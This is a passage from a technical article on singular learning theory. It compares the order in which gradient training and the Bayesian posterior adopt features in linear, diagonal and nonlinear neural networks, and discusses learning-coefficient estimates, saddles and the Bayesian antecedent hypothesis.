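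All regions of a single network share one prior, which gives exactly low-rank weights zero probability, so the posterior can favour only a thin neighbourhood of them. In the example of Watanabe and Amari, such a neighbourhood of the zero function has the same $\tfrac12\log n$ penalty as the network's other regions, so the penalty cancels when we compare them. For the posterior of one network we therefore need the first substitute, although it assumes that the data come from the wrong function. This assumption matters little when the missing features are weak.

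### Features too weak to see

Suppose the inputs are whitened, the output noise has unit variance, and the only missing feature has strength $s$. The least-squares estimate of $s$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so if $ns^2$ is well below 1, the true strength is much less than one standard error from zero.

The same conclusion holds for every other statistic. Removing the feature from the true function changes the distribution of a data set of size $n$ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $ns^2/2$. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of any event to $s\sqrt n/2$. With $s=0.05$ and 40 data points, the limit is about 0.16. The posterior is a function of the data, so its distribution across data sets is also nearly the same as it would be without the feature. With several missing features, $s^2$ becomes the sum of their squared strengths.

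Watanabe and Amari (2003), in *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities*, study the case between an invisible feature and a clear one by letting $s$ shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. They measure the Bayes generalization error, the expected excess loss from predicting by averaging over the posterior. For a fixed true function, this error is about $\lambda/n$.

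In their conference paper, Watanabe and Amari calculate this error for a model equivalent to a linear network with $N$ whitened inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The error times $n$ depends on $n$ and $s$ only through $ns^2$. For $N\ge2$ it starts at $1/2$, the learning coefficient of rank 0, and tends to $N/2$, that of rank 1. When $ns^2$ is large, it is approximately

$$\frac12\left(N-\frac{(N-1)(N-3)}{ns^2}\right).$$

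With four inputs and $ns^2=36$, this is 1.96, close to the final value of 2. The change from one coefficient to the other is gradual. With two inputs, the error exceeds its final value once $s\sqrt n$ passes about 2.8, and with three inputs it does so when $s\sqrt n$ is between about 3.8 and 6.8. With four or more inputs, the error always stays below its final value.

### When the posterior adds a rank

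Now let the target have several features of strengths $s_1>s_2>\cdots$. Using the first substitute, we can assign to the neighbourhood of the best rank-$r$ fit the free energy

$$F_r\approx nL_r+\lambda_r\log n-(m_r-1)\log\log n .$$

Here $L_r$ is the expected loss of that fit. Adding feature $r+1$ lowers the expected loss by $s_{r+1}^2/2$. If we ignore the multiplicities and constants, the regions of ranks $r$ and $r+1$ have equal free energy when

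$$\frac{n s_{r+1}^2}{2}=(\lambda_{r+1}-\lambda_r)\log n .$$

Below this sample size the lower rank has more posterior weight, and above it the higher rank does. For a two-layer network of width 4 with feature strengths 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the equation gives the following transitions.

| Strength | Increase in $\lambda$ | $n$ at which $ns^2=1$ | $n$ at the transition | $ns^2$ at the transition |
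|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 6 | 49 | 7.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 25 | 120 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 647 | 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 400 | none | none |

The fourth feature does not raise $\lambda$, so it adds no penalty proportional to $\log n$ and the equation gives no transition. For the other three, the formula predicts a period when a statistical test could detect the feature but the posterior still favours the lower rank.

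These numbers come from an asymptotic formula applied to small samples, and the terms it omits are as large as those it keeps. Including the $\log\log n$ terms moves the first transition from 49 to about 26. Ranks 1 and 3 then have equal free energy near $n=215$, and rank 2 never has the lowest free energy, so the posterior moves directly from rank 1 to rank 3. The fourth feature would enter near 1,600, but the penalty for adding it there is only $\log\log n\approx2$, and the formula leaves out constants that could easily be that large.

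Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of such a constant in their small nonlinear network. When they include a rough estimate of the prior's contribution, one predicted transition moves from about 327 data points to about 380.

The transition also varies between data sets because of noise. The improvement in fit from adding a feature has mean $ns^2/2$ and standard deviation about $s\sqrt n$. At the first transition in the table, the mean is 3.9 and the standard deviation is about 2.8.

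A more systematic error comes from treating $s$ as fixed. Compare ranks 0 and 1, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weights within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss when the true function has one feature of small strength $s$. For tolerances well above $s^2$, the feature makes little difference, and the volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^{\lambda_0}$. Only below $s^2$ does it shrink like $\varepsilon^{\lambda_1}$. If we join the two laws at $\varepsilon=s^2$ and ignore constants and logarithmic factors, we get

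$$V(\varepsilon)\approx s^{2\lambda_0}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{s^2}\right)^{\lambda_1}\qquad(\varepsilon<s^2).$$

Setting $\varepsilon=1/n$ and taking minus the logarithm gives a complexity of $\lambda_0\log n+(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)\log(ns^2)$. The feature therefore adds $(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)\log(ns^2)$ to the complexity instead of $(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)\log n$, as long as $s$ is small compared with the matrices that the prior typically produces. At the first transition in the table, this reduces the added complexity from 3.9 to 2.1.

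With this cost, the condition for a transition becomes

$$\frac{ns^2}{2}=(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)\log(ns^2),$$

which has no solution unless $\lambda$ rises by at least $e/2\approx1.36$. In the network of width 4 the first feature raises it by only 1. So for a small $s$, there may be no distinct period in which the posterior favours rank 0 although the feature is visible. The feature would instead enter gradually once $ns^2$ reaches a value of order one, with the constants deciding exactly when.

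Such a period is more plausible in larger networks. When all three widths are 100, the first feature raises $\lambda$ by 25. With $s=0.4$, the transition comes at about 2,400 data points according to the first equation and about 1,800 according to the corrected one. Both estimates leave out constants, which may grow with the width. The dependence on strength is more reliable than the exact numbers, since both equations give a transition sample size proportional to $1/s^2$, apart from logarithmic factors.

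### Why estimates turn negative

For most networks no exact coefficient is available, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Lau and colleagues draw weights near a point $w^*$ from a density proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

and calculate

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\bigl(\text{average of }L_n(w)-L_n(w^*)\bigr).$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull towards $w^*$. The factor $\beta$, called the inverse temperature, weakens the influence of the data, so $n\beta$ acts as the sample size. Lau and colleagues use $\beta=1/\log n$. They sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent on small batches of data with added random noise. Near a minimum, the average excess loss is about $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so the estimate is close to $\lambda$.

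In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) suggest why such estimates can work even when $w^*$ is not a minimum. They decompose a distribution over sequences of text into modes, much like decomposing a matrix into singular vectors, and delete the weak ones. If this changes the loss and its gradients very little, the estimate also changes very little. The sampler then effectively measures the coefficient for a simpler true distribution, and $w^*$ may be a minimum for that distribution. This is the first substitute in another setting, although they say they have not completely resolved the question.

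In their theorem, $\beta$ also sets the resolution, because a larger $n\beta$ makes weaker modes count. In a linear network, $n\beta=10$ would hide features with strengths well below 0.3. Chen and Murfet report using $n\beta=10$ and $\gamma=300$ for a language model with 6.9 billion weights. For these settings, their theorem requires the gradient of the loss to change by less than 30 times the distance moved in weight space. They had no measurements of this for large language models, but cite an image network in which the number was about 150. It is therefore uncertain whether the theorem applies in practice.

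The estimate $\hat\lambda$ is negative whenever the sampled weights have a lower average loss than $w^*$, which can happen when the missing features are strong enough to influence the sampler. At a minimum of the expected loss, this should happen only if the sampler leaves the neighbourhood or the sampling noise is large. At a saddle, it can happen without either, because the density is higher in the directions in which the loss falls.

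The two-weight network shows where the sign changes. Near the origin, $L-L(0)=-s\,ab+a^2b^2/2$. If the pull towards the origin is strong, so that $\gamma$ is much larger than both $n\beta s$ and $\sqrt{n\beta}$, the weights are approximately Gaussian with variance $1/\gamma$. Expanding the average to leading order gives

$$\hat\lambda\approx\frac{n\beta}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac12-n\beta s^2\right).$$

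With a pull this strong, the estimate is far below 1/2, the coefficient for a true function of zero. The estimate is positive when $n\beta s^2<1/2$ and negative above that, so it changes sign at roughly the point where the missing feature becomes detectable at the effective sample size $n\beta$. If the pull is weaker than $n\beta s$, it can no longer hold the sampler near the origin, and the weights drift towards the hyperbola of global minima.

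Chen and colleagues saw this kind of escape in their experiments. When they used the same setting for all points, the estimates at high-loss critical points were negative, and the loss dropped to a lower level during some sampling runs. The negative estimates still put the critical points in the expected order.

To get usable values, they chose the step size separately for groups of critical points with similar loss, from $5\times10^{-7}$ at the highest losses to $5\times10^{-5}$ at the lowest. They ran the sampler ten times at each point and discarded any run in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the point. Two of the low-loss critical points had known coefficients of 7 and 8.5, and the estimates for them were 7.7 and 9.0. They had no exact coefficients for the high-loss points.

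Smaller steps and discarded runs remove the negative values, but at a saddle they also change what the estimate measures. A sampler with tiny steps may stay nearby only because it has not had time to leave, so a longer run could give a different answer. Discarding the runs that descend leaves out the part of the neighbourhood with lower loss. Lau and colleagues note that a strong pull towards $w^*$, set by a large $\gamma$, can overwhelm the gradient of the loss and make the estimate insensitive to the local geometry.

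## When the two orders agree in linear networks

Linear networks are simple enough to calculate both orders and compare them. On the Bayesian side, take the saddle where the network has learned a set $S$ of features. To leading order, its neighbourhood has the free energy

$$F_S\approx nL_S+\lambda_{|S|}\log n,$$

with the learning coefficient calculated as if the saddle's own function had generated the data. In a fully connected network this coefficient depends on how many features are in $S$, but not on which ones. Among the saddles of a given rank, the one with the lowest loss therefore has the lowest free energy at every sample size. So for any inputs, the posterior adopts features in order of how much loss they remove. Training adopts them in order of how fast their weights grow, and the two orders match only if the features that grow fastest also remove the most loss.

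### Whitened inputs

With whitened inputs, the weights for a feature of strength $s$ grow at rate $s$, and learning the feature reduces the loss by $s^2/2$. Training learns the feature after a time proportional to $1/s$, and the posterior shifts to solutions that include it when $n/\log n$ reaches $2\Delta\lambda/s^2$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the increase in the learning coefficient from adding the feature. In a network with a narrow hidden layer, both processes therefore add features from strongest to weakest.

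The two orders agree because the growth rate and the loss reduction both increase with $s$. Sharing the same saddles would not be enough to make them agree. A network could add ten features one at a time in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and every one passes only through saddles of the loss.

As features get weaker, the required sample size grows faster than the training time. In the network of width 4, features of strength 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 had learning times of about 16, 31 and 58, and sample thresholds of about 49, 120 and 647. From the first feature to the third, the time increases 3.6-fold and the sample size 13-fold. This difference matters for attempts to match the two processes step by step. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bayesian theory to reinforcement learning and matches it to training by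 setting $n$ to the number of episodes sampled so far, which is proportional to the number of training steps. If a similar rule matched the two processes at the first feature here, training would learn the third after the equivalent of 175 data points, long before the posterior includes it at 647.

The posterior can also skip a rank that training visits. Plot every saddle as a point, with $\lambda$ on the horizontal axis and the loss on the vertical axis. Since

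$$\frac{F_S}{n}\approx L_S+\frac{\log n}{n}\,\lambda_{|S|},$$

the saddle with the lowest free energy is always a corner of the lower-left boundary of the convex hull of these points. A saddle above that boundary never dominates the posterior.

In the network of width 4, the first feature raises $\lambda$ by 1 and the second by 0.5. The rank-1 saddle lies above the boundary if $s_2^2>s_1^2/2$, that is, if the second feature is more than 71% as strong as the first. With strengths of 0.4 and 0.3, the leading terms predict that the posterior moves directly from rank 0 to rank 2 at about 46 data points. Training still pauses at rank 1 if the initial weights are small enough. When all three widths are 100, the two increases in $\lambda$ are 25 and 24.5, so the posterior skips rank 1 only if the second feature is at least 99% as strong as the first.

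### Inputs with unequal variances

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated but have different variances. Let output $i$ be $c_i$ times input $i$ plus noise, with $c_i>0$, and let input $i$ have variance $v_i$. Then $\Sigma_{yx}$ is diagonal, and its diagonal entries $v_ic_i$ are the growth rates near the origin. Learning feature $i$ reduces the loss by $v_ic_i^2/2$. The coefficient is squared in the loss reduction but not in the growth rate, so a feature with a low-variance input and a large coefficient can reduce the loss more than another feature while growing more slowly.

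| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Input variance | 1 | 0.25 |
| True coefficient | 1 | 3 |
| Growth rate | 1 | 0.75 |
| Loss removed | 0.5 | 1.125 |

The network learns the first feature before the second. If both features start with a strength of $10^{-6}$ in the network and use orthogonal hidden directions, the first is half learned at time 6.9 and the second at 9.9. The loss falls from 1.625 to 1.125 and then to zero, so the larger drop comes second.

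The posterior adopts the second feature first. Suppose, for example, that all three widths are 100, the other 98 inputs have no effect on the outputs, and the noise in each output has a standard deviation of 4. The free energy then includes the squared-error loss divided by 16. The leading terms predict that the posterior adopts the second feature at about 2,830 data points and the first at about 6,930. It never favours the first feature alone, because the second alone has the same $\lambda$ and a lower loss. A standard Gaussian prior disfavours the second feature because it needs larger weights, but this adds only about 2 to its free energy, whereas its advantage in fit is already about 110 at 2,830 data points.

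For two such features with $c_2>c_1$, the orders disagree exactly when

$$\sqrt{v_1/v_2}\;<\;c_2/c_1\;<\;v_1/v_2 .$$

In the example, these limits are 2 and 4, and the ratio of the coefficients is 3. When the variances are equal, both limits are 1, so the orders cannot disagree.

With only one hidden unit, training even discards a feature it has learned. The unit first aligns with the first feature, and the network approaches the saddle where it has learned only that feature. The second feature alone gives a better rank-1 fit, so swapping the two still lowers the loss. Linearizing gradient flow at the saddle gives one growing direction, with a rate of 0.21. After a plateau, the network replaces the first feature with the second, and the loss falls from 1.125 to 0.5. The posterior has no corresponding intermediate stage. In a network with spare hidden units, the second feature can also grow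 in an unused hidden direction, at a rate of 0.75, so the network adds it before it can replace the first.

Near the origin, the weights grow along the singular vectors of $\Sigma_{yx}$, while the features at the saddles come from the eigenvectors of $\Sigma=\Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\Sigma_{xy}$. In the example, both sets of directions are the coordinate axes, and only their order differs. With correlated inputs, the directions can also differ, so the weights may initially grow along a mixture of features. With $D$ features there are $\binom Dr$ saddles of rank $r$, and Zhang and colleagues describe determining which one training approaches as a non-trivial open problem. The example shows that training does not always approach the one with the lowest loss.

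Zhang and colleagues also tested their growth rates on images of handwritten digits, whose pixels are far from whitened. They trained two-layer linear networks with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and two outputs to tell one digit from another. They predicted the second plateau by removing the top eigenvector of $\Sigma$ from the outputs and taking the largest singular value of what remained of $\Sigma_{yx}$. This gave a rate of 3.90 for telling 0 from 1 and 1.38 for telling 3 from 5. The second plateau was longer for digits that are harder to distinguish, roughly as expected from the rates. The assumption that training first reaches the best rank-1 fit therefore seems to have worked reasonably well here.

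Researchers have also found that networks combining several kinds of input, such as images and sound, can learn the less useful input first. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) develops a theory of why such networks rely too heavily on one kind of input. In it, Zhang and colleagues describe the intermediate saddle as a solution that uses only the faster-to-learn input. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) calls it "superficial modality preference" when the input learned first contributes less to lowering the loss. It gives an example with artificial data and notes that the condition for this preference depends only on the data's statistics.

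### Wide hidden layers

When the inputs are whitened again, widening the hidden layer until it has at least as many units as the inputs and outputs combined barely changes training, which still adds one rank at a time. But the learning coefficient and the multiplicity are now the same at every rank, so the leading terms of the free energy favour full rank at any sample size.

By the volume law, near any matrix $B$, the set of weights with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ and the set of matrices with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ both have volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{d_xd_y/2}$. A smooth prior on the weights therefore gives the end-to-end matrices a probability density that is finite and positive everywhere, including at low rank. So instead of undergoing the transitions, the posterior behaves as in ordinary linear regression, where a feature of strength $s$ becomes distinguishable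 from noise at about $n=1/s^2$.

The strongest features still become detectable first, so features appear in the same order as in training. But the posterior never concentrates on low-rank matrices. When there is too little data to detect a feature, the posterior spreads over a range of strengths for it, whereas at the corresponding plateau in training the feature's strength is close to zero.

### Diagonal networks

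For diagonal networks, Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, calculate the whole training sequence without assuming whitened inputs. Their network has one output,

$$f(x)=\sum_i u_iv_ix_i ,$$

so feature $i$ has the coefficient $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. They start every $v_i$ at zero and every $u_i$ at $\sqrt2\,\alpha$, measure time in units of $\log(1/\alpha)$, and let $\alpha$ go to zero. Their only assumption about the data is a technical condition that holds almost surely when the inputs come from a continuous distribution.

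At each saddle, some coefficients are zero and the others minimise the loss given those zeros. The sequence of saddles depends on a running total for each coefficient,

$$z_i(t)=-\int_0^t\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta_i}\,dt' .$$

While a coefficient is close to zero, its weights grow exponentially at a rate given by this derivative. The total $z_i$ therefore measures their growth on a logarithmic scale and reaches $+1$ or $-1$ when the weights are large enough to affect the loss.

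The algorithm of Pesme and Flammarion stays at each saddle until another total reaches $+1$ or $-1$. It then jumps to the minimum of the loss under the constraint that coefficients with a total of $+1$ cannot be negative, those with a total of $-1$ cannot be positive, and all others must be zero. The loss falls at every jump. The last point is the best fit or, if several fits are equally good, the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Pesme and Flammarion prove that gradient flow converges to this sequence as $\alpha$ goes to zero, but they give no rate of convergence. Researchers in compressed sensing had already proposed the same algorithm for a different purpose.

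The sign constraints can return a feature's coefficient to zero. Two inputs with variances 1 and 0.1, covariance 0.2, and true coefficients $-0.2$ and 2 reproduce the saddles in their two-feature example. When the loss is half the average squared error, the algorithm gives the following sequence.

| Time of arrival | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
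| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 6.7 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.012 |
| 23.3 | −0.2 | 2 | 0 |

The first feature activates before the second because its gradient at the origin is 0.2, compared with 0.16 for the second. Its coefficient is initially positive, although the true value is negative, because its input is correlated with the second feature's. Once the second feature activates, the best fit requires a negative coefficient on the first. The first feature's total is still $+1$, so its coefficient cannot become negative yet, and the feature switches off. It reactivates with the correct sign once its total has fallen to $-1$.

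The last wait also shows that the current saddle alone does not determine when the next jump happens. The first total has to fall by 2 at a rate of 0.12, which takes 16.7 units of time. If it had started from zero, the wait would have been half as long. Pesme and Flammarion also reject the common belief that following the direction of most negative curvature out of each saddle predicts the sequence. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether, in other networks, the next saddle depends only on the current one.

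In the Bayesian analysis of this diagonal network, $\lambda$ is the same for every set of active features, and the multiplicity depends only on how many are active. The posterior therefore always favours the second feature alone over the first alone, while training visits both but favours the first.

The two orders agree again if the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and have nearly equal variances. Pesme and Flammarion prove that if, in addition, only $r$ of the true coefficients are nonzero, training activates the corresponding features one at a time, from the largest coefficient to the smallest, at times close to $1/|\beta_i|$, and never deactivates any. The condition on the inputs is strict, since for true coefficients of 3, 2 and 1 it requires the covariance matrix of any six inputs to have all its eigenvalues within about 2.7% of 1. The posterior also includes the larger coefficients first,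 but each active feature adds only $\log\log n$ to the free energy, so the leading terms give at most a weak threshold.

The initial weights can change the order in which features activate, even with whitened inputs. Pesme and Flammarion note that if $u_i$ starts at $\alpha^{k_i}$ instead, the algorithm weights the features differently. Feature $i$ then activates at about $k_i/|\beta_i|$. With coefficients of 0.4 and 0.2 and exponents of 3 and 1, the activation times are 7.5 and 5, so the weaker feature activates first. The posterior does not depend on the initial weights, so its order stays the same.

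### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker connection than a shared order. Under their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, whenever training moves from a plateau near one critical point to a plateau near another, there is a sample size at which the regions around those two points change places in a ranking by free energy. They call this change the Bayesian antecedent of the training transition. Neither region has to dominate the posterior.

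To see when an antecedent exists, suppose that a training step lowers the loss by $\Delta L$ and changes the learning coefficient by $\Delta\lambda$. Without the constant terms, the two free energies are equal when

$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

Chen and colleagues conclude that this equation has a solution if and only if the learning coefficient $\lambda$ rises. Strictly, the ratio on the right must also be at least $e\approx2.7$, the smallest value of $n/\log n$ for $n>1$. The condition involves only the two saddles at the ends of the step, so any step that lowers the loss and raises $\lambda$ satisfies the hypothesis, apart from that small-sample exception.

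A training sequence can therefore satisfy the hypothesis at every step and still differ from the posterior's sequence. In training, the network of width 100 with unequal input variances learns the first feature and then the second. The first step lowers the loss and raises $\lambda$ by 25, and its antecedent is at about 7,090 data points. The second step raises $\lambda$ by 24.5, and its antecedent is at about 2,760. The antecedents occur in the reverse order of the training steps, and the posterior never concentrates on the first feature alone.

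Chen and colleagues give an additional condition that detects this mismatch. If the antecedents come in the same order as the training steps, the line joining the visited saddles in the plot of loss against $\lambda$ must become less steep at each step. In the example it becomes steeper. This condition compares only the saddles that training visits, but for those saddles to dominate the posterior in the same order, they must be all the corners of the plot's lower-left boundary, which also depends on the saddles that training misses.

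Other steps have no antecedent in the leading terms because they lower the loss without raising $\lambda$. This is true of every step in a wide network, and of the step where a network with one hidden unit exchanges the first feature for the second. The constant terms can still create a crossing in such cases. For the exchange, with unit noise and a standard Gaussian prior, the rough method that Chen and colleagues use for the prior would put the antecedent at about three data points, far too few for the free energy formula to be reliable.

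Elliott and colleagues use the hypothesis to predict that policies in reinforcement learning become more complex as they improve, but they call the exact relation between the posterior and training an open challenge. They derive their thresholds for local minima and need an extra condition when a minimum is not global. In linear networks, every plateau except the last is at a saddle, so applying the hypothesis there also depends on what replaces the learning coefficient.

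The table compares the two orders in each case, using the leading terms of the free energy. Every case assumes small initial weights of equal scale.

| Network and inputs | Training | Posterior | Antecedent for each step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow hidden layer, whitened inputs | Strongest feature first, at times proportional to $1/s$ | Strongest first, at sample sizes roughly proportional to $1/s^2$, possibly skipping ranks | Yes, while $\lambda$ rises |
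| Width 100, input variances 1 and 0.25 | First feature, then both | Second feature, then both | Yes, but in reverse order |
| One hidden unit, same two inputs | First feature, then the second in its place | Second feature only | Not for the exchange |
| Wide hidden layer, whitened inputs | Strongest first, one rank at a time | Strongest become visible first, with no low-rank stages | No |
| Diagonal, nearly whitened inputs | Largest coefficient first | Largest first, with only a $\log\log n$ penalty | Not from $\lambda$ |
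| Diagonal, correlated two-feature example | First feature, second feature, then both | Second feature, then both | Not from $\lambda$ |

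## Subnetworks as saddles in nonlinear networks

A nonlinear network has no end-to-end matrix, so rank no longer measures how complicated its function is. But at the low-rank saddles of a linear network, a narrower network could compute the same function, and this property carries over to nonlinear networks. Weights with this property, where some hidden unit is inactive or redundant, form a subnetwork. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) explain that the singularities of nonlinear networks turn a smooth Bayesian prior into a singular one and also slow gradient learning, causing plateaus.

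### Adding a unit to a critical point

Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output,

$$f(x)=\sum_i v_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. Let $e=f(x)-y$ be the error on a data point, and write $\mathbb E$ for the average over the data. For half the average squared error, the gradients are

$$\nabla_{v_i}=\mathbb E\bigl[e\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\bigr],\qquad \nabla_{w_i}=v_i\,\mathbb E\bigl[e\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,x\bigr].$$

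Suppose that both averages are zero for every unit, and that we add a unit without changing the function. The errors stay the same, so the averages for the existing units are still zero, and we only need to choose the new unit so that its own gradients are zero too.

Copying a unit works for any activation function. The new unit has the same incoming weights as an existing unit, and the two split the existing unit's outgoing weight $v$ into $pv$ and $(1-p)v$. Both have the same averages as the original, so the gradients vanish for every real $p$, including negative values and values above 1. One critical point of the narrow network therefore gives a line of critical points in the wider one.

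Silencing sets the new unit's incoming and outgoing weights to zero, and it works if $\sigma(0)=0$. Setting only the outgoing weight to zero is generally not enough, because the gradient with respect to that weight, $\mathbb E[e\,\sigma(w\cdot x)]$, is usually nonzero. Half-connected units in linear networks behave the same way.

Rescaling works for the ReLU activation, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so the new unit can have $a$ times the incoming weights and $b$ times the outgoing weight of an existing one, for any positive $a$ and any $b$. The existing unit's outgoing weight is then multiplied by $1-ab$. For linear units, the new unit can also mix the weights of several others.

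Fukumizu and Amari found the copying and silencing constructions, and Zhang and colleagues added the other two. The constructions also work in any layer of a deep network.

### Saddle or local minimum?

In a linear network without a bottleneck, all these points are saddles unless they are global minima. With nonlinear units, some can be local minima. A small example has both kinds. Let the two inputs be independent standard Gaussians, let the units be quadratic, $\sigma(z)=z^2$, and let the target be $6x_1^2+3x_2^2$. The best fit with one unit is $7x_1^2$, with a loss of 12. The coefficient is above 6 because the unit partly compensates for the missing second term. Adding a small amount $t$ of $x_2^2$ to this function would lower the loss by about $8t$.

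A network with two units can fit the target exactly. It can also compute $7x_1^2$ in many ways, which differ in how easily the weights can produce the missing $x_2^2$ term.

| Weights of the two units | Change that lowers the loss | Type of point |
|---|---|---|
| Second unit silent | Raise its outgoing weight and its weight for $x_2$ to $t$; the loss falls by about $8t^3$ | Saddle |
| Two copies, outgoing weights 3.5 and 3.5 | Turn the copies towards $x_2$ and $-x_2$ by $\delta$; the loss falls by about $56\delta^2$ | Saddle |
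| Two copies, outgoing weights 14 and −7 | None nearby | Local minimum |
| Second unit reads $x_2$, outgoing weight 0 | Raise the outgoing weight to $t$; the loss falls by about $8t$ | Not critical |

In the third row, all nearby weight settings have one positive and one negative outgoing weight. The network can therefore curve upwards in only one direction of the input space, while the target curves upwards in two.

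Fukumizu and Amari give a general test for copies. Move the incoming weights of the two copies apart, by $(1-p)\delta$ and $-p\delta$, so that the first-order effects on the function cancel. To second order, the loss then changes by

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\delta^\top C\,\delta,\qquad C=v\,\mathbb E\bigl[e\,\sigma''(w\cdot x)\,xx^\top\bigr].$$

If the narrow network is at a local minimum with a positive definite Hessian, the signs of the eigenvalues of $C$ determine which points on the line are local minima. When the eigenvalues are all positive, the points with $0<p<1$ are local minima and the rest are saddles. When they are all negative, the local minima are the points with $p<0$ or $p>1$. When both signs occur, every point is a saddle. With a single input and no bias term, $C$ is a number, so some of the points are local minima unless $C$ is zero. Silenced units, by contrast, always give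 saddles in the paper's setting.

Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, extend the classification to any number of copies, for smooth activation functions and a single output. They also prove that copying a unit at a saddle produces only saddles. This holds because, if the copies move together, the wide network can follow any path of the narrow one, including the paths that lower the loss.

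So a subnetwork can trap training in a nonlinear network. But according to Zhang and colleagues, the saddles that training visits from small initial weights are the silenced, rescaled or linearly mixed kind, not plain copies.

### Effective width in different architectures

Each construction also gives a set of weights that gradient flow cannot leave. Two identical units receive identical gradients and stay identical, and a silent unit stays silent. If all the weights of one ReLU unit are a fixed positive multiple of another's, they stay that multiple. Each independent relation lowers the effective width by one, as linear dependence does in a linear network.

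What counts as a unit depends on the architecture. A ReLU unit adds a kink to the function, along the line or plane where its input changes sign. Units whose incoming weights point in the same direction share a kink, so 50 of them can have an effective width of 1. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a kernel, a small set of weights that the layer applies at every position of the input. In an attention layer, a unit is an attention head, which uses key and query weights to calculate how strongly each token draws on the others, and value weights to produce the output.

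Which constructions work for attention depends on whether it uses a softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into proportions that add up to one. Linear attention has no softmax, so a head with zero key and query weights outputs zero and can be silenced. With a softmax, the same head averages all tokens equally. Its value weights then usually have a nonzero gradient even when they are zero, so silencing fails, but copying still works.

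Zhang and colleagues trained small linear, ReLU and quadratic networks, linear and ReLU convolutional networks, and linear attention models on tasks that needed two units. All six paused at a saddle with an effective width of 1. They also trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units to tell one handwritten digit from another. The loss dropped suddenly twice, and each time one more singular value of the first-layer weights grew. The third largest singular value stayed close to zero.

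The theory behind these observations is less complete than for linear networks. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) prove that along gradient descent's optimal escape direction from the origin, the largest singular value of the $\ell$th weight matrix is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times any other. For the sixteenth layer, that is a factor of at least 2, so the deeper layers are closer to rank 1 without reaching it. They suggest that training then visits saddles of increasing bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of intermediate values through which the function can be computed.

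### Quadratic units and the luck of the draw

In a linear network, all hidden units turn towards the same feature at the same rate, and the data determine which feature comes first. Quadratic units compete with each other instead. Zhang and colleagues write the function of a unit as $v\,w^\top Z(x)\,w$, where $Z(x)$ is a matrix that depends on the input. This covers both quadratic networks and linear attention, where $w$ contains the key and query weights. Near the origin, gradient flow is approximately

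$$\dot v=w^\top S\,w,\qquad \dot w=2v\,S\,w,\qquad S=\mathbb E[y\,Z(x)].$$

The right-hand sides are quadratic in the weights, so doubling a unit's weights quadruples its speed. The simplest equation of this type, $\dot v=v^2$, has the solution

$$v(t)=\frac{1}{1/v(0)-t}.$$

If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0008, the first reaches 1 at time 999, when the second is still at about 0.004. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, as in a linear network, the second would be at 0.8 when the first reached 1. For the full equations, Zhang and colleagues consider Gaussian initial weights of size $\varepsilon$ and a matrix $S$ with both positive and negative eigenvalues. They derive that when one unit reaches order one, all the others are almost surely still of order $\varepsilon$. The network therefore comes close to a saddle where only one unit is active.

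The wait for the next unit depends on how far behind it started. In the example, the second unit needs an additional time of about 250, but it would need about 1,000 if it had started at 0.0005. Adding units shortens the plateaus because it makes the largest initial weights more similar. In simulations of linear attention, adding heads also shortened the plateaus. So did making all the feature strengths equal, but this did not remove the later plateaus, as it would in a linear network.

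Initial weights can also change the order of the features. Suppose that $S$ has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, of sizes 2 and 1. A unit with $v>0$ grows along the positive eigenvector and a unit with $v<0$ along the negative one. If each unit starts along its own eigenvector with $|w|^2=2v^2$, the size of $v$ obeys $\dot v=2sv^2$, where $s$ is the size of the eigenvalue, and becomes large at time

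$$\frac{1}{2s\,v(0)}.$$

A unit that starts at 0.001 on the stronger feature takes 250 units of time, and one that starts at 0.003 on the weaker feature takes 167, so the weaker feature is learned first. In a linear network, the corresponding times are $\log(1/\varepsilon)/s$, or about 3.5 and 5.8, so the stronger feature is still learned first, despite its smaller starting value.

Two training runs on the same data can learn the features in different orders if they start from different weights. The posterior does not depend on the initial weights, so at most one of those orders can match the Bayesian order. If two features are equally strong, the posterior favors neither, but the initial weights determine which one each training run learns first.

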